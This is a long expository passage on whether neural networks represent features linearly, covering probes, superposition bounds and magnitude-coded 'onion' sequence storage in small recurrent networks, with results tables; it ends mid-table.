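# Nonlinear and magnitude-coded representations as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis

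## What the linear representation hypothesis claims and what would count against it

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, which in a language model usually has thousands of entries. The linear representation hypothesis holds that every property of the input that the network represents, called a feature, has its own direction in the space of these vectors, and that the whole vector is the sum of the directions for the features present. Examples of features are "the text mentions a cat" and "the third token is c", where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model takes in as one unit.

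The idea grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if gender had a direction. Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis for neural networks in general in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a tool that works only with directions.

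### An example with two numbers

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the network uses them to store two features, "cat" and "happy". (The pair comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), but the numbers here are simpler.) Let the vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" be (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 then has the activation vector 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3).

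A linear probe recovers a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations. The weights (1, −1) give 5 − 3 = 2, the strength of "cat", and the weights (0, 1) give 3, the strength of "happy". In a real network, researchers don't know the right weights beforehand, so they fit them to activation vectors collected from labelled inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, they also set a threshold and count the feature as present when the sum is above it.

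An intervention edits the activation vector and checks whether the network's output changes accordingly. In the example, subtracting 3·(1, 1) removes the happiness and leaves (2, 0). The probes now give 2 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and if later layers use the vector in the way assumed, the output should still be about a cat but no longer be happy. Subtracting along the probe's weights instead, 3·(0, 1), leaves (5, 0). The happiness reading still falls to 0, but the cat reading rises from 2 to 5. So the vector used to read a feature can differ from the vector used to add or remove it, even in a network where everything is linear.

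### Claims that can fail separately

The example satisfies several conditions, but a real network could satisfy only some of them. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had conflated the idea that each feature is a single direction with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah proposed reserving the word "linear" for the mathematical sense. Under that definition, the vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and a more intense feature has the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

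Addition fails if the vector for a cheerful text about a cat is not the sum of the cat vector and the happy vector. One sign of this would be an intervention that works in some contexts but not others, depending on which other features are present. Support for addition comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If activation vectors are sums over a fixed stock of features, dictionaries of different sizes should recover the same features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features,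 compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical baseline. This is fairly good evidence that many features combine by addition. The unmatched 30% could reflect imperfect training as easily as a failure of addition.

A feature can obey addition and still need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Categories whose members sit at the corners of a polytope also need more than one dimension. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Olah thinks that most existing methods would adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such shapes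 can emerge when a network compresses features that each have one direction. In those cases, the shape is a by-product and the hypothesis survives.

The scaling condition is the easiest to overlook. Doubling the cat vector should mean "more strongly about cats" and never "about dogs". But some features hold a value instead of an intensity. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark showed that linear probes can read the latitude of a place from a language model's activations. Lengthening a vector that stores latitude would move the place north, which changes the fact instead of intensifying it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls such features value-coding and says they may be an exception to mathematical linearity. The onion representation of small recurrent networks breaks the condition outright, because a token's scale marks its position in the sequence. Since a linear probe works for latitude,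 a successful probe doesn't prove that scaling holds.

Olah considered adding a condition that a linear function can retrieve a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. Linear storage does not in general guarantee linear readability, though the 2022 paper had treated one as a consequence of the other.

### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

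Garg and colleagues state each half of the hypothesis as a formula. If z is the list of feature strengths in an input, linear storage means that the activation vector is Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the features' vectors. Linear readout means that there is a second matrix B, whose columns are the probes, such that every entry of BᵀAz is within some tolerance ε of the corresponding entry of z.

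With two features in two dimensions, both hold exactly. If we add a third feature, "rain", with the vector (0, 1), then a text with rain at strength 1 and nothing else has the activation vector (0, 1). For this vector the cat probe returns −1 and the happy probe returns 1, although neither feature is present. No choice of weights can fix this, because three exact probes would need a three-by-three table of readings with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table has rank 3, and two dimensions allow rank 2 at most. If only one feature is ever active at a time, we can still recover it and its strength exactly by checking which of the three directions the vector points in and then measuring its length, but this procedure is not a weighted sum.

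Like the three-feature example, real networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, but on a much larger scale. Researchers call this superposition, and it can work because only a few features are active on any one input. The table gives the number of dimensions needed to store m features when at most k are active at once, leaving out constants that depend on the tolerance.

| Readout | What the result guarantees | Dimensions |
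|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Exact recovery on every input | k log(m/k) suffice |
| Linear | Error below ε on every input | k² log m suffice; (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear | Error below ε with high probability on a given input | k log m suffice |

The nonlinear result dates from 2006 and comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Of all the lists of feature strengths that could have produced the activation vector, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size. In February 2026, Garg and colleagues proved the two bounds for linear readout on every input. For a fixed number of features, doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and nearly quadruples the number a linear decoder needs.

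The factor of k² comes from interference between features. A probe picks up a little from every other active feature, and in the worst case all of it has the same sign. To keep the total below ε with k features active, each pair of directions may overlap by at most ε/k. Random directions for m features overlap by less than μ once the space has about (log m)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives a requirement that grows as k² log m for fixed ε.

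Proving that no other arrangement does much better is harder, because storage vectors and probes can differ. Garg and colleagues start from the table of readings BᵀA, whose rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if there are too few dimensions, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that at least one probe responds by more than ε/k to each of k other features, with the same sign each time. When those k features are active together, the probe is wrong by more than ε.

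Garg and colleagues prove that essentially the same lower bound applies when the probe only has to tell whether each feature is on or off, using one threshold per feature, and that adding a bias term or a monotonic activation function after the weighted sum does not help. The square does not cap how much a network can store, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the obstacle is features being active at the same time, and that at a fixed k, the number of features one linear map can read still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

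In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) drops the strict requirement that the readout work on every input, and requires only that it succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. If feature directions are random, the interference then mostly cancels and k log m dimensions suffice. With the constants from the two proofs, a million features, 20 of them active, and a tolerance of one half, the random construction behind the worst-case bound needs about 88,000 dimensions. Vompa's formula, with no noise and a 1% chance of failure, gives about 3,100, which is within the range of actual language models.

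Vompa thinks the per-input guarantee is the one that matches how networks usually operate. That seems plausible for ordinary text, but the proof assumes independent random directions, which trained networks do not have. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that their interference helps the readout. The same overlap causes errors in a text about Christmas in July. A linear probe could therefore do well on typical inputs and still fail on unusual combinations of features.

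The vector that stores a feature and the vector that reads it (its probe) can also differ in high dimensions. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's storage vector and its probe are almost at right angles, and the storage vectors of different features nearly coincide, yet the readout still works. The two kinds of vector merge into a single direction per feature only when both must have a length close to 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the difference to changes of coordinates. If every activation vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, a storage vector v becomes Mv, but the probe weights w must become M⁻ᵀw to preserve the readings. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Such a change of coordinates generally doesn't preserve angles, so a finding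 that two concepts are orthogonal depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike a finding about readout.

### All features or some

Smith (2024) separated a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, which says that some are. One clear exception refutes the strong form. The weak form is already well established, because researchers have found many features, such as sentiment in movie reviews, political leaning and the Golden Gate Bridge, with a direction that probes can read and interventions can change.

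Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is barely a hypothesis, because a defender can answer any counterexample by replying that the feature was not among the "some" that the claim covers. Supporting cases do not establish a general law either, since evidence about one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or later models. They propose narrowing the claim, which becomes testable only once it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The claim is then that a linear function of the activations at that layer predicts that feature on that dataset with an error below a stated tolerance.

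Whether a representation appears linear can depend on how the feature is defined, which dataset is used and which layer is examined. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer when the researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" against "your piece". Under the first definition alone, the representation would have appeared nonlinear. Results also vary between datasets. GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one. The best-known theoretical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer before the output, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open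 problem.

They also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe shows that a linear function can extract the information from the activations. Testing whether later layers use that information requires an intervention.

The survey's definition makes the hypothesis easier to test, but it covers only readout and use, not addition or scaling. A direction that stores latitude meets this definition, although it arguably fails Olah's scaling condition. Anyone proposing a counterexample therefore has to name the condition it breaks, as well as the model, layer, feature and dataset. If a flexible nonlinear probe recovers a feature that the best linear probe misses, that is evidence against linear readout, but it doesn't show whether the network stores the feature as a sum.

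### Co-occurrence and the origin of word vectors

Some of the geometry that researchers find in networks may come straight from the text that the networks learned from. The simplest relevant statistic is co-occurrence, how often two words appear near each other. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of words i and j, and P_ij the frequency with which they turn up together within a short window of text. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

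PMI(i, j) = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

The denominator is the rate at which the pair would appear by chance. If i makes up one word in 1,000 and j one in 500, they would appear together by chance once in every 500,000 pairs. If the actual rate is one in 50,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

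Word vectors can be derived from these numbers because the training of word2vec, the best-known method for making them, depends on the text only through counts of words and pairs. Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for its use as a word and one for its use as context. Training raises the dot product of one word's word vector and another's context vector whenever the pair occurs in the text, and lowers it whenever the pair occurs among randomly drawn ones. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) sets the derivative of the training objective to zero and finds that these two effects balance when the dot product equals the PMI minus log n, where n is the number of random pairs drawn for each real one. With n = 5, the pair above should have a dot product of about 0.7. The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to match every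 pair; with fewer, training produces an approximation that favours frequent pairs.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, make the link to geometry more direct by using a normalised co-occurrence matrix. Its entries are close to the PMI for word pairs that co-occur at near their chance rate. The coordinates of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude. Anyone with the counts can therefore compute the arrangement without training a network. According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), several studies indicate that the co-occurrence matrix already contains the "king" and "queen" pattern, and the pattern persists even after researchers remove from the text the word pairs that exemplify the analogy.

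## How small recurrent networks store a sequence by magnitude

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found the onion representation in networks that only repeat short sequences. Their paper, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, starts with two linear explanations of how such networks remember a sequence. Both worked for large networks but failed for the smallest ones, which mark a token's position by the scale of its representation. Lee and colleagues list the finding among the counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

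### The repeat task

In the repeat task, a network reads one to nine tokens, each chosen at random from 30 symbols, and then a special token that marks the end of the input. It must then output the same tokens in the same order. Csordás and colleagues generated 1 million sequences for training and 5,000 for testing, with no overlap. An answer counts as correct only if every token matches.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single activation vector, its state, from each step to the next. When the output phase begins, the state is the only record of the input, so it has to contain every token and its position. The task is convenient to study because researchers have only one vector to examine and know in advance which features it must hold. During the output phase, each token the network outputs becomes its next input (autoregressive feedback).

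Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six widths (the number of entries in a network's state) from 48 to 1,024. Networks of width 128 or more repeated almost every test sequence correctly. Those of width 64 scored 97%, and those of width 48 scored 95%.

### How the network updates its state

The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. The more common long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two state vectors, and Csordás and colleagues preferred the GRU because it has only one to edit. At step t, a GRU combines the vector for the current token, x_t, with the previous state, h_{t−1}:

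z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

u_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here σ squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The vector u_t is the new content, and the gate r_t controls how much of the old state goes into it. The gate z_t controls how much of the new content enters each entry of the state. Where z_t is 1, the new content replaces the old value, and where it is 0, the old value stays. (The convention varies: in Dive into Deep Learning's *Gated Recurrent Networks*, a gate near 1 keeps the old content.)

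The same equations can store a sequence in quite different ways, depending on how z_t changes over time. Suppose for simplicity that the new content depends only on the current token. The share of token j that remains in an entry at the end of the input is then z_j times (1 − z_k) for every later token k. For three tokens, this gives:

| Gate at tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Final share of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
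|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.286, 0.103 | 0.641, 0.256, 0.103 |

A constant gate gives the most recent token the most weight. If the gate stays open until the second token and then shuts, the entry contains only the second token. If it closes gradually, the entry contains all three tokens, each at 0.4 times the scale of the one before.

### One subspace for each position

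Csordás and colleagues first guessed that a GRU stores the token at each position in a separate subspace of its state, a set of directions used for nothing else. If so, copying the contents of the third position's subspace from one state into another should change only the third token of the output.

The subspaces are hard to find because they need not line up with individual entries of the state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two results, subtracts 1.8 and outputs yes if the total is positive. Changing the inputs from (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes both hidden numbers, from −0.34 and 0.94 to 0.60 and 1.28.

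To check whether the first hidden number stores p, we can copy it from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). If it does, both inputs should now count as 1 and the answer should be yes. But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer remains no. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first number, and rotate again, the total is 0.08 and the answer is yes. So the network stores p along a single direction that mixes its two hidden numbers. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent.

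Csordás and colleagues extended the method to also learn which rotated dimensions belong to which position. They did not fix the number of dimensions per position in advance, because a network might use more for the first token, which is always present, than for the ninth, which is usually absent. Some dimensions could also remain unassigned, for instance to hold the length of the sequence.

Suppose the intended output is b, d, a, c. One run of the GRU reads f, d, e, c, which is wrong in positions 1 and 3. Another reads b, g, a, h, which is right only in those positions. The swap copies the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first, and it succeeds if the GRU then outputs exactly b, d, a, c. Training adjusts only the rotation and the assignment of dimensions, while the GRU's weights stay fixed.

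The swap succeeded every time at width 1,024 and 91% of the time at width 512. Networks of these widths store each position in its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The success rate fell to 18% at width 256, 1% at width 128 and zero at the two smallest widths.

### One subspace for each pair of tokens

The second guess was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the sequence b, d, a, c, a network would store (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). After outputting a, a network that receives its own output as feedback could look for the pair that begins with a and output the second member, c.

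However, storing pairs is not enough to solve the whole task. In the sequence a, b, a, c, two pairs begin with a, so the pairs alone don't determine whether b or c follows each a. About three quarters of nine-token sequences contain a repeated token, and the networks handle those too. Csordás and colleagues conclude that even a network that stores pairs must have an additional mechanism.

To test this guess, the researchers changed the swap to replace pairs. A token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two pairs, so changing it means replacing both, and the replacements must come from a sequence with the same neighbouring tokens. The researchers changed only one token at a time, because changing more would have replaced most of the state. The swap succeeded 97% of the time at width 256 and 54% at width 128, but only 1% at widths 64 and 48. A network with one subspace per token would also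 pass this test, because the pair swap copies everything the token swap copies, and more. The failure at the smallest widths is therefore evidence against both guesses.

The swap could also have failed because the method cannot find subspaces in such small states. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received a blank token at every output step instead of their own last output. At width 64 the pair swap succeeded on 95% of trials in these networks, so the method can find subspaces at that size. At width 48 the swaps mostly failed, but these networks had not learned the task reliably, so the check is uninformative there.

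### A toy model of the onion

The third explanation came from looking at the gates. In a network of width 1,024, the gates for different entries of the state closed sharply and at different positions, like the gate in the second row of the table above, so each entry stopped changing and kept the content of a particular position. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, like the gate in the third row. That would store every token in the same entries, with later tokens at smaller scales.

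Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show how such a code could work. Its state h starts at zero, and a separate number s, the current scale, starts at 1. For each input token, the model adds s times the token's vector to h and then multiplies s by a constant γ, which they set to 0.4. The first token enters at scale 1, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.16. When the output phase begins, s is reset to −1 and shrinks by the same factor at each step, so as each output token is fed back, the model subtracts its vector at the same scale at which it was added. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. All five trained copies repeated every validation sequence correctly.

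Take two tokens with the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The sequence b, a, b gives the state

h = 1·(0, 1) + 0.4·(1, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16).

To read the sequence back, the model outputs the token with the larger entry at each step. The first is b, with 1.16 against 0.4. The model receives b as feedback, and subtracting it at scale 1 leaves (0.4, 0.16). The entry for a is now larger, so the model outputs a. Subtracting a at scale 0.4 leaves (0, 0.16), which gives the final b. The name "onion" comes from the way each step peels off the outermost layer and exposes the next.

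The method works only if each token outweighs all the later ones combined, because in the worst case the later tokens are all the same. For b, a, a, a with γ = 0.4, the entry for a is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624, which is below the 1 for b. With γ = 0.6, it would be 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, and the model would wrongly output a first. In a sequence of unlimited length, the later scales add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only when γ is below 0.5.

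The model has to read tokens from an onion representation in order. To reach the fifth token, it must first remove the four above it, and if it misidentifies one, it subtracts the wrong vector and corrupts what is left. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits recall in forward or reverse order and could not serve as a general memory.

### Editing one layer

To find out whether real GRUs use such a code, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace a single token in the state. If the token at position j is to change from old to new, the edit is

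h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = g·γ^j + βj + b.

E holds one learned vector for each of the 30 tokens, and s_j is the scale for position j. The vectors g, γ, β and b each have as many entries as the state (this b is unrelated to the token b). The term γ^j lets the scale decay exponentially, as in the toy model, and βj adds a linear change with j.

In the toy example, changing the second token of b, a, b from a to b means adding 0.4·((0, 1) − (1, 0)) to (0.4, 1.16). The result is (0, 1.56), which is the state for b, b, b, since 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56.

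The table gives the share of edited states from which the GRUs output exactly the intended sequence, averaged over five networks at each width.

| Width | Swap, one subspace per token | Swap, one subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

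At widths 48 and 64, only the onion edit works. Extra flexibility probably isn't the reason, because at width 64 the edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers, while the rotation and assignment in the swaps have about 2,600. As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which forced the scale to change by the same step at every position in every entry. Accuracy was then 21%, which indicates that the edit depends on learning how the scale changes with position.

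The onion edit also succeeds 94% of the time at width 1,024, where the swaps show that each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because the gates in all their networks start open and then close as the sequence goes on. The edit gives each entry of the state its own decay rate, so a mixture of fast and slow rates can roughly imitate gates that close one after another. The edit's success alone therefore can't establish that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for one at the two smallest widths is that the edit works there while both swaps fail.

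However, the edit succeeded only 41% of the time on the width-64 networks without feedback, where the pair swap succeeded 95% of the time.

Networks of width 128 are harder to classify. Csordás and colleagues group them with the larger networks that have a subspace for each position, but the token swap succeeded on only 1% of trials at this width. The pair swap worked on about half the trials and the onion edit on 89%, so these networks look closer to an onion or a mixture of codes.

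The edit also tests a looser idea than the toy model, in which a token keeps the same direction at every position, because separate decay rates let the direction change. Suppose a token has the vector (1, 1) and its two entries decay by factors of 0.4 and 0.8 per position. Its contribution is (0.4, 0.8) at position 1 and (0.064, 0.512) at position 3, and these directions differ by about 20 degrees. The edit's high accuracy is compatible with directions that turn somewhat between positions.

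### Which condition the onion breaks

In the toy model, the state is still exactly a sum of vectors, one for each feature, such as "the first token is b" or "the third token is b". It can be written as Az, the form that defines linear storage, if each column of A is a token vector multiplied by the scale for a position.

These networks are a counterexample to the claim that each feature has its own direction. The vector for "the first token is b" is (0, 1), and the vector for "the third token is b" is (0, 0.16), which points the same way. With 30 tokens and nine positions, 270 features would share 30 directions.

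The scaling condition also fails. Multiplying the vector for "the second token is a", 0.4·(1, 0), by 2.5 gives (1, 0), which is the vector for a different feature, "the first token is a". The loss of separate directions also affects readout. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the trained width-64 GRUs only about 1% of the time.

The evidence from interventions is more mixed. To replace one token with another, the onion edit adds a vector that depends only on the position and those two tokens. Steering a model along a linear direction works in much the same way, so the onion might count as linear if the only test were whether adding a vector works. But to make the edit, we have to know which token we are removing. If each position had its own subspace, we could overwrite the third token without knowing what it was. In an onion, no subspace contains the third token alone, which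 is why Csordás and colleagues place the code outside the linear representation hypothesis.

### Why small networks would use it

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion representation to limited space in the hidden state. Giving every combination of token and position its own direction would require 30 × 9 = 270 distinguishable directions (they write 300) in a state with 48 or 64 entries. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, which could all be orthogonal even at width 48. The same count applies to recurrent memory in general. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a state that must recall d features after delays of up to τ steps has to account for d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age.

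This argument is reasonable but incomplete. At most nine of the 270 features are active at once, so superposition could make up for the shortage of dimensions. The network also has enough capacity to store the sequence, since identifying one of about 2 × 10¹³ possible sequences takes about 44 bits, and 48 numbers of 16 bits each provide 768.

The networks without feedback are stronger evidence that width alone does not force a network to use an onion representation. At width 64 they repeated every test sequence correctly, compared with 97% for the networks with feedback. The pair swap shows that the networks without feedback used linear subspaces, so a linear solution fits into 64 dimensions. Feedback seemed to help only at width 48, where accuracy was 95% with it and 88% without it, but the results without feedback varied widely between networks.

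So feedback matters at least as much as width. Peeling requires the network to subtract the token it has just output, and feedback supplies that token as an input. Without feedback, the GRU would have to recompute its last output inside the state update. Plausibly, a narrow state makes separate subspaces harder to learn, and feedback makes the onion an easier alternative. The experiments do not establish why training finds the onion at width 64 when a linear solution exists. Csordás and colleagues suspect that larger models, including transformers, could face similar pressure to compress, but they did not test any.

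### How many layers fit

Because each layer is much smaller than the last, rounding eventually erases the innermost ones. Csordás and colleagues report that their networks easily used onions even in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes the format as having one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It covers the same range as the usual 32-bit format but with far fewer digits. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) gives its unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding to the nearest value, as 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039.

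In the toy model, the seventh token has a scale of 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.0041, just above that limit, and the eighth has a scale of 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.0016. If the first and eighth tokens are both b and the six between them are all a, the entry for b should be 1.0016. In bfloat16 this rounds to 1, because the next value up is about 1.0078, so the eighth token is lost. An entry that also holds the first token can therefore store about seven layers, two fewer than the task requires. For 32-bit numbers, whose unit roundoff is 2⁻²⁴, the same calculation gives about 19 layers.

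A slower decay would help only a little, because γ must stay below 0.5. Even at that limit, the ninth token would have a scale of 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0039, equal to the unit roundoff.

Trained GRUs can do better than this estimate because they are not restricted to one entry per token. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries carry redundant copies of the same information, so the network can combine them and tolerate rounding in each. They leave open how much an onion representation can store.

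### A later test on English words

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real words instead of random tokens. It studied an LSTM trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time, and measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as in an onion representation. The change stayed about the same size across positions in three untrained networks of the same design, so the decay came from training.

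Unlike in the toy onion, the direction in which a phoneme changed the state depended on the phoneme's position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions but nearly perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle at each step.

The researchers tested the spiral by editing the state to replace one phoneme in a word. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral edit succeeded 72% of the time and the onion edit 63%. When it turned an invented word into a real one, the figures were 93% and 90%. Swapping a separate subspace for each position succeeded 0% and 10% of the time, respectively. The spiral edit has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion edit, so its advantage does not come from more freedom to fit the data. Rotation helped only when combined with a steadily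 decaying scale. Adding it to the original onion formula slightly lowered accuracy, from 65% to 62%. The researchers think this is because the drift term in that formula already turns the direction.

The same experiments leave the exact shape of the decay uncertain, because a scale that changed by a constant amount per position did as well as an exponential one, both at about 65%. The LSTM results therefore support the idea that scale carries information about position, but not specifically the toy model's repeated multiplication by γ.

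Momeni and colleagues examined only one network, of one size, in one language. They propose testing whether the angle between successive positions grows towards 90 degrees in wider networks. If it does, the onion representation in small GRUs and the separate subspaces in large ones could be two ends of a continuum, with each position's directions moving further apart as the hidden state gains dimensions.

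## Which probes can recover a sequence from an onion representation

Csordás and colleagues edited the states of their GRUs and also trained five kinds of probe to read them. Each probe receives the state at the end of the input and has to recover the whole sequence. At width 64, the GRU repeats 97% of test sequences from that state, so the state must contain the information, and a probe that scores badly is unable to extract it.

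### Five probes on the same states

The linear probe computes 270 weighted sums of the state's 64 entries, one for each of the 30 tokens at each of the nine positions. At each position, it predicts the token with the largest sum. The two-layer probe adds a layer of nonlinear units between the state and the sums. Both probes predict all nine tokens at once.

The remaining probes output one token per step. The recurrent decoders are newly trained GRUs that start from the state. One receives its own last output at each step, as the original network does, and another receives no input. The onion probe instead follows a fixed procedure that Csordás and colleagues designed for onion representations.

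They ran all five on the GRUs trained with autoregressive feedback, which use an onion representation at width 64, and on the GRUs trained without it, which use linear subspaces. The table gives the scores at that width, averaged over five networks.

| Probe | GRUs trained with feedback | GRUs trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Two-layer network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent decoder without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
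| Recurrent decoder with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A linear probe can recover 89% of sequences from a GRU's 64-number state when the GRU stores them in subspaces. So neither the small size of the state nor poor training of the probe can explain why a linear probe recovers only 1% of sequences from the onion representation.

These scores appear to count whole sequences, because 1% is below the 3.3% expected from guessing one of 30 tokens at random. A probe that decoded each token correctly 60% of the time, independently, would get all of a nine-token sequence right only 1% of the time. The linear probe may therefore decode some tokens well, most likely the outermost ones.

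In the toy onion, a linear probe can recover the first token of a sequence but not the second. For the sequence c, a, b, the state's entries for c, a and b are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and the entries for all other tokens are 0. The probe can find the first token by picking the largest entry. To find the second, it would have to give 0.4 a higher score than both 1 and 0. If it gives the entries a positive weight, c scores highest, and if it gives them a negative weight, the absent tokens score highest.

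A two-layer network can pick out a middle range of values, but one range per position is not enough. If the token a came first as well as second, its entry would be 1.4 instead of 0.4, so the probe has to recognise both values as meaning that a came second. The number of ranges to recognise grows with each later position in the sequence.

The experiment supports the conclusion that fairly small decoders don't learn to read an onion representation unless they receive their own outputs as input. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read one at all, which is too strong. The onion probe takes only the state as input, so we could lay its nine steps end to end as one deep network that produces all the answers in a single pass. The recurrent decoder without feedback also recovered a quarter of the sequences.

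### How the onion probe peels a state

The onion probe repeats two operations. Let r_0 be the state at the end of the input. At step j, a classifier f looks at what is left of the state and picks a token:

y_j = the token with the highest score in f(r_{j−1})

The probe then subtracts that token's vector at the scale for position j:

r_j = r_{j−1} − s_j ⊙ E[y_j]

E and s_j have the same form as in the onion edit.

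One classifier can handle all nine steps because the remainder always has the same form. In the toy model, peeling the first b off b, a, b leaves (0.4, 0.16), which is 0.4 times (1, 0.4), the state for the shorter sequence a, b. So a classifier that ignores overall size can treat each remainder as a new sequence. The onion probe's classifier is a two-layer network with layer normalisation, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread. Csordás and colleagues found that normalisation greatly sped up training but was not strictly necessary.

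The loop is the important part of the onion probe. With a two-layer network inside the loop, the probe scores 97%, while a two-layer network that predicts all positions at once scores 4%. Picking a single token at each step also removes noise, because the classifier only has to rank the right token first for the probe to subtract that token's exact vector instead of a noisy estimate.

Parameter count doesn't explain the difference. The linear probe learns 17,550 parameters at width 64, while the onion probe learns 2,176 for its token vectors and scales, plus the classifier's weights.

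The scores at other widths help classify the networks that were hard to classify from interventions alone. The scores below are all from GRUs trained with feedback.

| Width | Linear | Two-layer network | Recurrent decoder without feedback | Onion probe |
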